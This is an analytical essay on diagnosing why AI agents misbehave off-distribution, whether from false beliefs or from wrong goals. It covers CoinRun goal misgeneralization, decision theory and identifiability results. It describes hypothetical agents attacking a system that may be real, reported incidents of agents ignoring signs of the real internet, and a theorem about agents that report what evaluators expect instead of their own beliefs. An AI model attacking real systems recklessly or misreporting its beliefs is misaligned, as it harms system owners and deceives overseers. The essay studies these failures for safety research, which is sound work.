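# Telling perceptual error from wrong goals when an agent misbehaves off-distribution

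## Two explanations of the same failure

An artificial agent can behave well throughout training and then do something harmful in a situation unlike any it met there, which researchers call off-distribution. There are usually two possible explanations. The agent may be pursuing the goal its designers intended but hold a false belief about its situation. This is a perceptual error, whether the false belief comes from a camera image or from a chain of inference. Or the agent may have a wrong goal, meaning that it ranks outcomes differently from its designers and would misbehave even with true beliefs. Telling the two apart is a problem in AI safety, but many of the concepts it requires are older. Decision theory supplies a precise vocabulary for beliefs and goals, and philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another.

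### The coin at the end of the level

The usual example comes from CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and collects a coin, which in the ordinary game is always at the far right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens whatever leads to reward. The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, it reached the coin reliably. The team then moved the coin to a random but accessible spot in each level. The agent mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still clearing obstacles and dodging enemies. It picked up the coin only when it happened to run into it.

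Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a player that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The difference of 3.63 points may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one recorded level, the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Armstrong's company was presenting its own remedy in the same paper, and the scoring differed from that of Koch's team. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a consistent result from a replication at DeepMind. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned almost the same reward as before.

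The failure is fairly easy to reduce. Koch's team trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels, then tested each agent with every coin moved. They counted runs in which the agent reached the end of the level without the coin separately from runs in which it died or got stuck. With random coins in only 2% of training levels, agents reached the end without the coin much less often, and the share of such runs kept falling as the percentage rose. Shah's team found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere.

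A theorem helps to explain why a few unusual training levels matter so much. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) separates levels where a stand-in goal (run to the end) and the true goal (get the coin) call for the same behaviour from "distinguishing" levels, where an agent can do well by the stand-in and badly by the true goal. The paper scales returns from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible) and assumes that training is imperfect, finding some policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action) whose average return is within ε of the best. If at most a fraction ε of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most ε on average, so the training objective doesn't rule it out. For example, if the coin is placed at random in 2% of levels, a policy that ignores it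 loses up to 2% of the return, and training that gets closer to the optimum than this policy does must find a better one.

As a remedy, the same paper replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. A policy that ignored the coin would soon face only levels where the coin had been moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of optimal under this objective, called minimax expected regret, stays within ε of optimal on any mix of levels drawn from the same space. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type misgeneralized less often than ordinary training, but sometimes still did. The proof also requires a reliable reward in the unusual levels, which designers may not have. It covers which policies survive training, not how they work internally. In the main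 result, the policy receives the whole level as input, including the coin's position, but the proof doesn't establish whether a policy that runs past the coin has used that information.

### What the definition leaves open

Researchers call this type of failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent trained on a correct reward stays competent off-distribution but pursues something other than the intended objective. Koch's team wanted the CoinRun agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, which distinguishes this case from one in which the designers rewarded the wrong thing.

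In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent's skills do not carry over to the new situation. The slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the CoinRun work by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, show an example in which changing the image's contrast corrupts what the agent sees. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a three-dimensional world, where an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past reward. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

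Sorting failures into capability failures and goal misgeneralization does not separate perceptual errors from wrong goals, because of how goal misgeneralization is defined. Koch and colleagues ascribe an objective to an agent whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". They do not assume that the network represents the objective anywhere. Shah and colleagues do the same but also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Now imagine an agent that wants the coin and firmly believes that coins always lie at the far right. It runs competently to the end of every level. "It is trying to reach the end" predicts its behaviour very well, and a little tuning might well correct it. Although its only fault is a false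 belief, it could count as a case of goal misgeneralization by either definition.

In a small grid world, the team compared how probable a path is if it came from a goal-directed agent with how probable it is if it came from a simple device that maps whatever is in front of it to a move. A path to the goal's old position got a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path from a policy whose skills had broken down got 0.0674. So the calculation separates competent failures from incompetent ones. But it can't separate a wrong goal from a perceptual error, because an agent that wants the goal but is mistaken about where it is would take the same path to the old position and get the same 0.9999.

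### Unseen, mistaken or unwanted

At least three explanations are consistent with the agent running past the coin. It may fail to detect a coin in an unfamiliar place, mistake the end wall for its target, or recognize the coin correctly but not have the goal of reaching it.

Perceptual errors do happen in this game. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, which failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory and chose each move from a single image. The agent drifted too far to the right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared it could not avoid a collision. Another time, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate of its chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for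 a single time step. The researchers also edited the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other hazards hardly changed. The edited agent still avoided the buzzsaws it could detect, so the extra losses are better explained by its impaired perception than by a new goal of hitting buzzsaws.

Is the moved coin a case of the same type? The network that Hilton's team studied did have an internal feature that responded to coins, and when Koch's team ran that network on levels with moved coins, it ran past them too. That counts somewhat against plain blindness, but only somewhat. The yellow-brown shape that passed for a coin happened to stand next to a wall, which is where the coin had stood in training, and a detector tuned to coins beside walls might not respond to a coin in the middle of a level. (Whether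 a state like that is about coins at all is a question about its content, meaning what the state represents.)

There is better evidence on whether the agent treats the wall as its goal. The network has an "actor" output, which chooses the moves, and a "critic" output, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Koch and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent that treated the wall as its goal should have stopped there or come back. "Move right" describes the actor better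 than "get to the wall", which describes the critic, and "get the coin" describes neither. Because the two outputs point to different goals, it is somewhat awkward to speak of *the* goal of this agent.

The remaining explanations are that the agent doesn't see the moved coin, or that it sees the coin but doesn't want it. The experiments so far do little to distinguish them. In either case, making the coin invisible would leave the agent's reward unchanged, and the critic's insensitivity to the coin is also consistent with both. A third possibility, perhaps the most likely for a network this simple, is that the agent learned neither to track the coin's position nor to want the coin separately from progress to the right, because running right had reached the coin in every training level. If so, the agent has neither a false belief about the moved coin nor a considered preference against it,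 and the question of which one caused the failure has no good answer.

The same ambiguity appears in the team's other games. They trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It went for the yellow star almost every time. It may value yellow things, or it may mistake the star for the gem. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. This agent seems both to value keys beyond their use and to mistake a picture of its own keys for keys in the maze.

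In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects at a time, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 runs for each pairing. Although nothing in training bore on most of these pairs, a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often, with 89.73% accuracy on pairs held back from the fitting. Values from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. This is good evidence that off-distribution behaviour can have the structure of a preference ordering, but weaker evidence about what determines an object's place in that ordering. Brown and Young define a preference by which object the agent reaches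 first, so a high score might mean that the agent values the object, or that the object looks to the network like the one it learned to fetch. A single score per object would represent degrees of resemblance to a target just as well.

### Belief, goal and expected utility

Decision theory offers a way to state the difference exactly. List the states the world might be in and the actions open to the agent. The agent's beliefs are a probability p(s) for each state s. Its goals are a utility u(s, a) for each combination of a state and an action a, a number that is higher the better the result is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action is then

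EU(a) = sum over all states s of p(s) × u(s, a)

and the agent picks the action for which this sum is highest. The survey *Decision Theory* attaches utilities to outcomes, which comes to the same thing here, since the state and the action together fix the outcome. Philosophers mostly treat the formula as advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it as a theory of how people should decide, and notes that economists often use it to describe how people do decide. Diagnosis needs the descriptive use. One has seen what the agent did, and wants to know which beliefs and which utilities produced it. None of this requires a network to carry out the sum explicitly. It requires only that the agent act as if it did, and a network that follows a bare habit of moving right may not satisfy even that in any useful way.

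A perceptual error is a fault in the agent's beliefs, p, and a wrong goal is a fault in its utility function, u. For example, suppose two CoinRun agents have each just passed a coin and can either run on or turn back for it. One assigns high utility to getting the coin and probability 0.99 to the coin being further on. The other assigns high utility to reaching the end of the level, whatever it believes about the coin. Both run on. Their policies are the same in this situation, and an onlooker sees only the policy.

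The obvious way to distinguish the two explanations is to give the agent the true belief, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the misbehaviour stops. We can call this the correction test. If the misbehaviour stops, the failure was a perceptual error; otherwise, the agent has a wrong goal. For example, the agent that expected the coin further on turns back once it knows where the coin is, but the agent that wants to reach the end of the level does not.

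This working definition shows why the known fixes for the CoinRun failure do not establish its cause. Adding random coins to the training levels may change what the network detects as well as what it pursues. The fix that Armstrong and colleagues tested has the same drawback. Their system inferred two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for the coin, and a human could pick the correct one by choosing between two pictures. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward and afterwards got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This extra training took place on levels with moved coins, so the network may have learned to see them there for the first time. The result therefore does not show that the fault lay in the goal, even though the human supplied one bit of information about the reward and none about where any coin was.

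### Three agents and a system that may be real

The definition needs a harder test than CoinRun, with agents that can be more or less confident in their beliefs. Suppose an agent can attack a computer system that is either a simulation, where an attack does no harm, or real, where it does. The system is in fact real. The payoffs below compare attacking with stopping, so stopping has a payoff of zero and an agent attacks whenever its expected payoff from attacking is above zero.

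| Agent | Probability it gives to "real" | Payoff if simulated | Payoff if real | Expected payoff of attacking | Response to certainty that the system is real | Stops once "real" passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +1 | −9 | +0.50 | stops | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | +1.9 | −0.9 | +0.50 | stops | about 0.68 |
| C | any value | +1 | +1 | +1 | attacks | never |

For agent A the sum is 0.95 × 1 plus 0.05 × (−9), or 0.95 − 0.45. For agent B it is 0.5 × 1.9 plus 0.5 × (−0.9), which is also 0.95 − 0.45. Agent C gains the same amount in either state, so its beliefs don't affect its choice, and all three agents attack.

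In the correction test, each agent becomes certain that the system is real. Attacking is then worth −9 to A and −0.9 to B, so both stop. It is still worth +1 to C, so C continues. By the working definition, A and B made perceptual errors and C has a wrong goal.

That seems right about C and about A, which thought harm was unlikely but would have cared a great deal about it. It seems much less right about B, which thought there was an even chance that the system was real and attacked it anyway.

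The thresholds in the last column show what is going on. Write g for the gain from attacking a simulation and l for the loss from attacking a real system. With probability p on "real", the agent attacks as long as (1 − p) × g is greater than p × l, which rearranges to

p < g / (g + l)

The limit is 1/10 for A and 1.9/2.8, or about 0.68, for B. It depends only on the payoffs, not on the agent's actual belief. A will attack only if it is more than 90% sure that the system is a simulation, while B will attack even if it thinks the system is twice as likely to be real as simulated.

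Suppose that A's payoffs are the ones the designers intended. For an agent with those payoffs and B's belief, attacking is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, so it stops. B's belief was poor, but it would have been good enough for an agent that gave the harm its proper weight. With B's payoffs and A's belief, the expected payoff of attacking rises to +1.76. B is reckless. It ranks the outcomes in the intended order but gives the harm far too little weight. This fault doesn't affect behaviour when an agent is sure that the system is real, because then only the sign of the payoff matters, and −0.9 and −9 are both negative. For the same reason, B's goal doesn't count as wrong under a definition that requires a wrong goal to lead to misbehaviour even with true beliefs.

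B can also be said to have a perceptual error, since the system was real and B gave that only an even chance. A more accurate belief would have stopped B, so correcting either the belief or the payoffs would prevent the failure. How much of the fault lies in the belief depends on the evidence B had. If there were clear signs that the system was real, B misread them badly. If the signs were balanced, 0.5 was the correct degree of confidence, and the whole fault lies in the payoffs. The correction test does not distinguish these cases, because it replaces the belief with certainty whether or not the old belief was reasonable.

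In a better test, the experimenter would raise the agent's probability for "real" in steps, rather than straight to certainty, and note where the attack stops. Between 0.10 and 0.68, A holds back while B attacks. This test is difficult because the experimenter has to set the probability directly. Evidence shown to both agents shifts their decisions together, so it cannot tell them apart.

The choice between A and B comes up in actual incidents. In its 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence of being on the real internet separately from recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not yet say how far the agent involved in an incident during one of its own tests had believed that the scenario was fictional.

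### Why the diagnosis matters

Diagnosis matters in practice because the remedy for one fault can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using a learned transition model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted results. A better transition model should reduce failures of capability. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better transition model can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong thing. Similarly, among the three attackers, accurate information about the target stops A, and stops B if it is conclusive enough, but it makes C's attack more likely to succeed.

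Koch and colleagues give a somewhat different reason for caring. They think a capability failure can do only limited damage, since the worst result is an accident, such as a self-driving car failing to brake. But an agent that capably pursues an incorrect objective can do arbitrarily great damage, and it grows more dangerous as it grows more capable. This comparison is fair for competent and incompetent failures, but it does not carry over to wrong goals and perceptual errors, because a perceptual error need not make an agent incompetent. Agent A attacks a real system with all the skill it has, and may do as much damage as C for as long as its false belief lasts. A stops once it learns the truth, though, so warnings, better sensors and clearly labelled test environments are useful for A and at best wasted on C.

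The opposite misdiagnosis is harmful too. Developers who mistook A for C would retrain payoffs that were already correct, and the agent could still treat real systems as simulations afterward.

The design of some agents makes the fault easier to look for. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, a planning agent with three separate learned models: one for the current state, one for transitions and one for reward. An error in the reward model may be a wrong goal, and an error in either of the others may be a false belief. The CoinRun agent instead uses a single network to turn images into moves. When Ngo and colleagues wrote, it was an open question how far networks of that type plan towards goals they represent internally.

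## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Agents A and B both had an expected payoff of 0.50 from attacking, although A thought harm unlikely and B merely gave it little weight. An observer could offer them many other options and see them choose alike every time. This follows from the formula for expected utility, and economists have argued about the problem since the early 1960s.

### Trading belief against utility

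Start with any agent that has probabilities p(s) and utilities u(s, a), and pick a positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply the agent's utilities in each state by k(s), divide its probability for that state by k(s), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

u′(s, a) = k(s) × u(s, a)

p′(s) = p(s) / (k(s) × Z), where Z = sum over all states s of p(s) / k(s)

In the new agent's expected utility, k(s) cancels in every term:

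EU′(a) = sum over all states s of p′(s) × u′(s, a) = EU(a) / Z

Z is positive and the same for every action, so the new agent ranks actions as the old one did and makes the same choices, despite having different beliefs and utilities. Since k(s) can be any positive number, an observer can start with any belief p′ that gives positive probability to the same states as p, then find utilities that produce the same choices by setting k(s) to p(s) / p′(s).

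A and B are related in this way, with k equal to 1.9 for "simulated" and 0.1 for "real". A's payoffs of +1 and −9 become +1.9 and −0.9, and its probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 both become 0.5.

| Agent | Simulated: probability × payoff | Real: probability × payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × (−9) = −0.45 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 × 1.9 = 0.95 | 0.50 × (−0.9) = −0.45 | 0.50 |

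The agents' choices depend only on the products of probability and utility, which are the same for both. Suppose an experimenter offers each agent a script that checks the target and attacks only if it is a simulation. This script is worth 0.95 to both A and B. A script that attacks only real systems is worth −0.45 to each, so both turn it down.

Agent C, which gains from attacking in either state, would accept the second script, so behaviour can reveal something about goals. Because k(s) is positive, rescaling never turns a loss into a gain, and a rich enough set of choices shows which result the agent prefers in each state, provided that it thinks the state possible and trusts the check. The choices can't separate how much weight the agent gives to a harm from how likely it thinks the harm is. The trade-off can therefore hide recklessness, but it can't hide a positive taste for harm in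 an agent that otherwise maximizes expected utility.

### Evidence moves both agents together

One might hope to separate A from B by giving them information. Suppose they find evidence that is L times as likely if the system is real as it is if the system is simulated. L is called the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, each agent multiplies its odds on "real" by L. With g for the gain from attacking a simulation and l for the loss from attacking a real system, as before, the agent stops once

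L × p(real) × l is greater than p(simulated) × g

For both agents, p(simulated) × g is 0.95 and p(real) × l is 0.45, so both stop when L passes 0.95 / 0.45, or about 2.1. At that point, A's probability for "real" has risen from 0.05 to its stopping threshold of 0.10, and B's has risen from 0.50 to its threshold of about 0.68. An observer sees both agents read the same log file and stop at the same line.

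This requires the agents to agree about how likely the evidence is in each state. If A thinks a customer database is a strong sign of a real system and B thinks it is a weak one, they will stop at different points. But that hardly helps the observer, who must now infer a third unknown, how each agent reads evidence.

To tell A from B, the experimenter can either measure the belief independently of the choice, perhaps by reading it from inside the network, or set the belief to a known value. For instance, suppose a random draw gives the system a one in five chance of being real, and both agents believe this. That probability lies between their thresholds, so A stops and B attacks.

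### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

Economists face the same difficulty when they infer people's beliefs from their bets. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adapts an example from a letter Robert Aumann wrote to Leonard Savage. A paralysed man may recover within a year, and his wife values extra money more if he does. In a draft of the same paper, Tsakas (2023) supposes that she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if money is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference implies that she thinks the chance is only 75%.

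Savage based subjective probability on choices between bets. In his theory, a person's choices, if they are consistent enough, fix a single probability for every event. To get a unique answer, he had to assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. He conceded to Aumann that this was a serious problem, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that Savage's axioms do not imply this assumption, so no choice could refute it. Savage's method could assign the wrong probabilities even to a person who has definite beliefs and obeys every axiom.

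Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives perhaps the simplest case. For any two prizes x and y, a person is indifferent between getting x if an event happens and y if it doesn't, and getting them the other way round. These choices fit a probability of 1/2 for the event, which is the usual conclusion, but they fit a probability of 1/3 just as well if prizes are worth twice as much to the person when the event happens.

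The assumption of state-independent utility is particularly unhelpful for diagnosing a misbehaving agent, because the value of an attack ought to depend on whether the target is real or simulated. Counting "harm to a real system" as a separate outcome with its own fixed utility would preserve the assumption but make Savage's method unusable. The method requires choices that compare an outcome's value across both states, and this outcome never occurs in a simulation.

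Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns both probability and desirability to propositions instead of separating states from outcomes, has a similar ambiguity. Ethan Bolker's representation theorem for it determines the probabilities uniquely only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. For example, suppose a good and a bad possibility have probability 1/2 each and desirabilities of +1 and −1. Probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 with desirabilities of +2/3 and −2 represent the same preferences. The average desirability is zero in both versions, and an onlooker can't tell from the preferences whether the agent considers the two possibilities equally likely.

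### Ways round the trade-off

The economist Jacques Drèze tried to solve this problem by using the agent's power to influence events. According to the survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, observable choices do not identify probabilities in "games against nature", where the agent cannot affect which state occurs. This changes when the agent can affect the state, which economists call moral hazard. Karni shows that if actions change the odds of the states, Z is no longer the same for every action, as it was in the derivation above, so it does not cancel out of the comparison.

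For example, suppose A and B can move the target into an isolated environment before attacking, and both think this cuts the odds of touching a real system to a fifth. A's probability of touching one then falls from 0.05 to about 0.01, and B's falls from 0.50 to 0.17. Isolating and then attacking is worth 0.90 to A and 1.43 to B, while the script that attacks only simulations is still worth 0.95 to both. A therefore chooses the script and B chooses isolation, so this choice distinguishes them.

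The observer can solve for the belief from enough such choices, without knowing beforehand how much the agent thinks isolation helps. In A's case, isolation multiplies the product for "simulated" by about 1.04 and the product for "real" by about 0.21. If the payoffs haven't changed, those factors come from the probabilities alone. The probabilities must add to 1 both before and after isolation, which is possible only if the probability of "real" started at 0.05.

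The method assumes that isolation does not change the payoffs, an assumption that Baccelli says the literature usually leaves unstated. An agent that dislikes working in a restricted environment, and dislikes it more when the target is real, would produce a false result. If both probability and utility can vary with the action, the original problem returns for each action separately. Baccelli finds that some theories of choice other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem, but concludes that it has no solution within classical expected utility.

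Another approach is to ask about choices under stated probabilities. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gets a unique probability by adding a second set of preferences, over lotteries that assign given chances to combinations of a state and a prize. This resembles the draw with a one in five chance, since it shows what the agent values when its own beliefs play no part. But somebody has to elicit these preferences. Nobody can put a wife into a lottery over her husband's health, so the researcher must rely on what she says she would choose.

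Tsakas proposes to measure belief through a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is connected to the first but that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose the paralysed man has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial, and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers but, given the outcome, doesn't care which treatment he had. The researcher offers her some bets on the treatment that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he doesn't. Within each set, money has the same value to her whichever side she takes, so the bets reveal her beliefs about the treatment conditional on whether he recovers.

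To see how this gives her belief about recovery, suppose the bets show that she thinks he had the drug with probability 0.75 if he recovers and 0.45 if he doesn't. Her overall probability for the drug is 0.5. If r is her probability of recovery, then

0.75 × r + 0.45 × (1 − r) = 0.5

which gives r = 1/6. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is 1/12. That is the belief she would have had without the trial. The method replaces the assumption that she doesn't care about her husband's health with the much more believable one that she doesn't care about his treatment for its own sake. For an artificial agent, the experimenter would need a proxy of this type and an agent that takes the bets at face value.

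### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

So far we have assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility perfectly. Real agents don't, so a much wider range of explanations can fit their behaviour. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, have known from the start that the same behaviour can fit more than one reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity, which remains even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

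"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" represents an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its failings, including false beliefs, so a perceptual error belongs to the planner and a wrong goal belongs to the reward function. The observer sees only the policy π and wants to know which pair produced it. The paper's first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one such planner outputs π no matter what reward function it receives.

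This may look like a trick, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. The natural reply is that such planners are absurd, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler explanation. Most of the paper is about why this reply fails. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that together yield π must contain nearly all the information in π, so no explanation can be much shorter than π itself. Three strange explanations come very close to that minimum:

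- The agent has no reward at all, and its planner always outputs π.
- The agent gets a reward for doing whatever π does, and its planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing whatever π does, and its planner greedily takes the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour can combine a reward with a planner that turns the reward into actions. Reversing both gives an explanation of the same behaviour that is about as simple. In the reversed explanation, the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always chooses the worst actions for getting it. So we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its negation.

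These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take only a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the strange ones, because human biases are intricate and people disagree about what counts as rational. This argument may be less convincing for a simple artificial agent than for a person. In CoinRun, the first item on the list amounts to a bare habit of moving right, which is possibly the best account of the network. A preference for simplicity might lead to the truth there, but it would favour the same type of account for an agent that really does plan.

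For diagnosis, the trade-off between A and B seems the more troubling result. Both are sensible agents, they are equally rational, and an investigator might put either description in a report. By contrast, nobody would seriously propose that an attacker is trying as hard as it can to avoid attacking and failing every time.

### Correct beliefs with an open goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to examine what training leaves undecided. These are graphs with separate types of node for facts about the environment, the agent's decisions and the utility it receives. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides. A change of situation is an intervention on the graph, such as a new rule for placing the coin. The paper calls an agent "robustly capable" over a set of situations if its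 policy is optimal in every one of them.

A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity if two utility functions, U and Ũ, have the same optimal policies in every training situation. In ordinary CoinRun levels, getting the coin and reaching the end are a pair of this type. Friedl and colleagues then say that an agent goal misgeneralizes if

1. it is robustly capable in the training situations with respect to the training objective U, and
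2. in new situations it is robustly capable with respect to some other utility Ũ, while its policies do very badly by U.

Their Lemma 1 applies to any training method that might output any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a Ũ that diverges sharply from it elsewhere, the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere and has a correct model of the world. This agent is also optimal for U during training, so its behaviour there provides no basis for rejecting it. The lemma shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one.

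Beliefs do not appear in this definition either, so an agent that wants the coin but is sure it is at the far right could again meet the conditions. Friedl and colleagues exclude this agent earlier, when they introduce the agent's own model of the world, by assuming that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The coin is in plain view, so by assumption the agent knows where it is. This simplification is reasonable for their purposes, but it rules out one type of perceptual error by stipulation, so it can't count as evidence that a real agent saw the coin.

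The assumption doesn't cover facts that the agent has to infer. In one of the paper's examples, a football referee wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes. The referee hears their report correctly, disregards it, and makes the wrong call. Similarly, an attacker that has to infer from file names and network traffic whether a system is real may read every line accurately and still reach a false conclusion.

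An agent's own report of its beliefs is useful evidence, but it is underdetermined in the same way as the rest of its behaviour. Developers could train an agent to answer questions by rewarding answers that they judge correct. Suppose they make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues' main theorem is that a method that does not favour any robustly capable agent over another may then produce one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge correct, instead of its own best guess. For example, an agent that labels computer code as correct or faulty might learn to predict a human engineer's verdict. Its labels would differ from its own best guesses only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

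### A known goal with open beliefs

Fixing the goal and leaving the beliefs open gives a similar result. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from its choices in an old one. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to an internal world model, that the observer can see the utility the agent receives, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the old environment.

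Even these generous assumptions may leave the agent's next choice open. Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the result. They construct two world models that agree on everything the AI could have observed in training, then consider patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of these patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. An AI with a perfect record and exactly the right goal might prefer either treatment, depending on which model it had learned. If it chose the worse one, an onlooker could easily suspect that it had the wrong goal.

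Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much an observer can conclude. They define the preference gap between two decisions as the difference in their expected utility as the agent judges it, which lies between −1 and +1. An observer can rule out a decision if the gap in favour of some alternative is certain to be positive. In the medical example, the lowest possible gap is −0.4 in favour of treatment 1 and −0.8 in favour of treatment 0, so the observer can rule out neither. The bounds tend to be more useful when the new condition was already common in training. If the AI knows that something about certain variables has changed but not what, the bounds fall to −1 and the observer cannot rule out any decision from past behaviour.

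All of this assumes the goal is known. When the AI may have learned a stand-in goal, the observer needs some assumption about how it relates to the true goal. If the stand-in is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the true goal is, the bounds in the medical example weaken to −0.64 and −0.82. With no such assumption, they fall to −1 again. The two papers show that the same bad choice in a new situation can come from a wrong goal with perfect beliefs or from the right goal with beliefs that were perfect in training. Each proof holds either the goal or the beliefs fixed, but an investigator would need to find out both.

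### Charity, typical biases and more environments

Philosophers have long answered this type of underdetermination with the principle of charity. Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. What they say depends both on what they believe and on what their words mean, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson proposed assuming that the speakers are mostly right about their surroundings, and then working out the meanings. David Lewis extended the idea to desires, arguing that an interpreter should ascribe the beliefs and desires that the agent ought to have, given its life history. Dennett's intentional stance similarly starts from the beliefs and goals that a rational agent in that position ought to have.

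Charity excludes absurd explanations, such as an agent that wants the opposite of everything it does. It is much less useful when an agent has misbehaved, because the two halves of the principle conflict. Suppose there were clear signs that the attacked system was real. Charity about beliefs implies that the agent noticed them, and so was reckless or had a wrong goal, while charity about goals implies that it meant no harm, and so must have missed them. To choose, the interpreter has to decide which fault is less likely in this agent, which was the original question. Lewis's appeal to life history doesn't obviously help either, because if training was ambiguous between two goals, it is unclear which one the agent "ought" to have acquired.

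A more specific remedy is to assume that the agent makes particular types of mistake. Many researchers in inverse reinforcement learning assume noisy rationality, which means that the agent usually takes the best action and is less likely to take an action the worse it is. Others allow for known human biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the bias and the preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some assumptions of this kind are necessary. They call them normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational.

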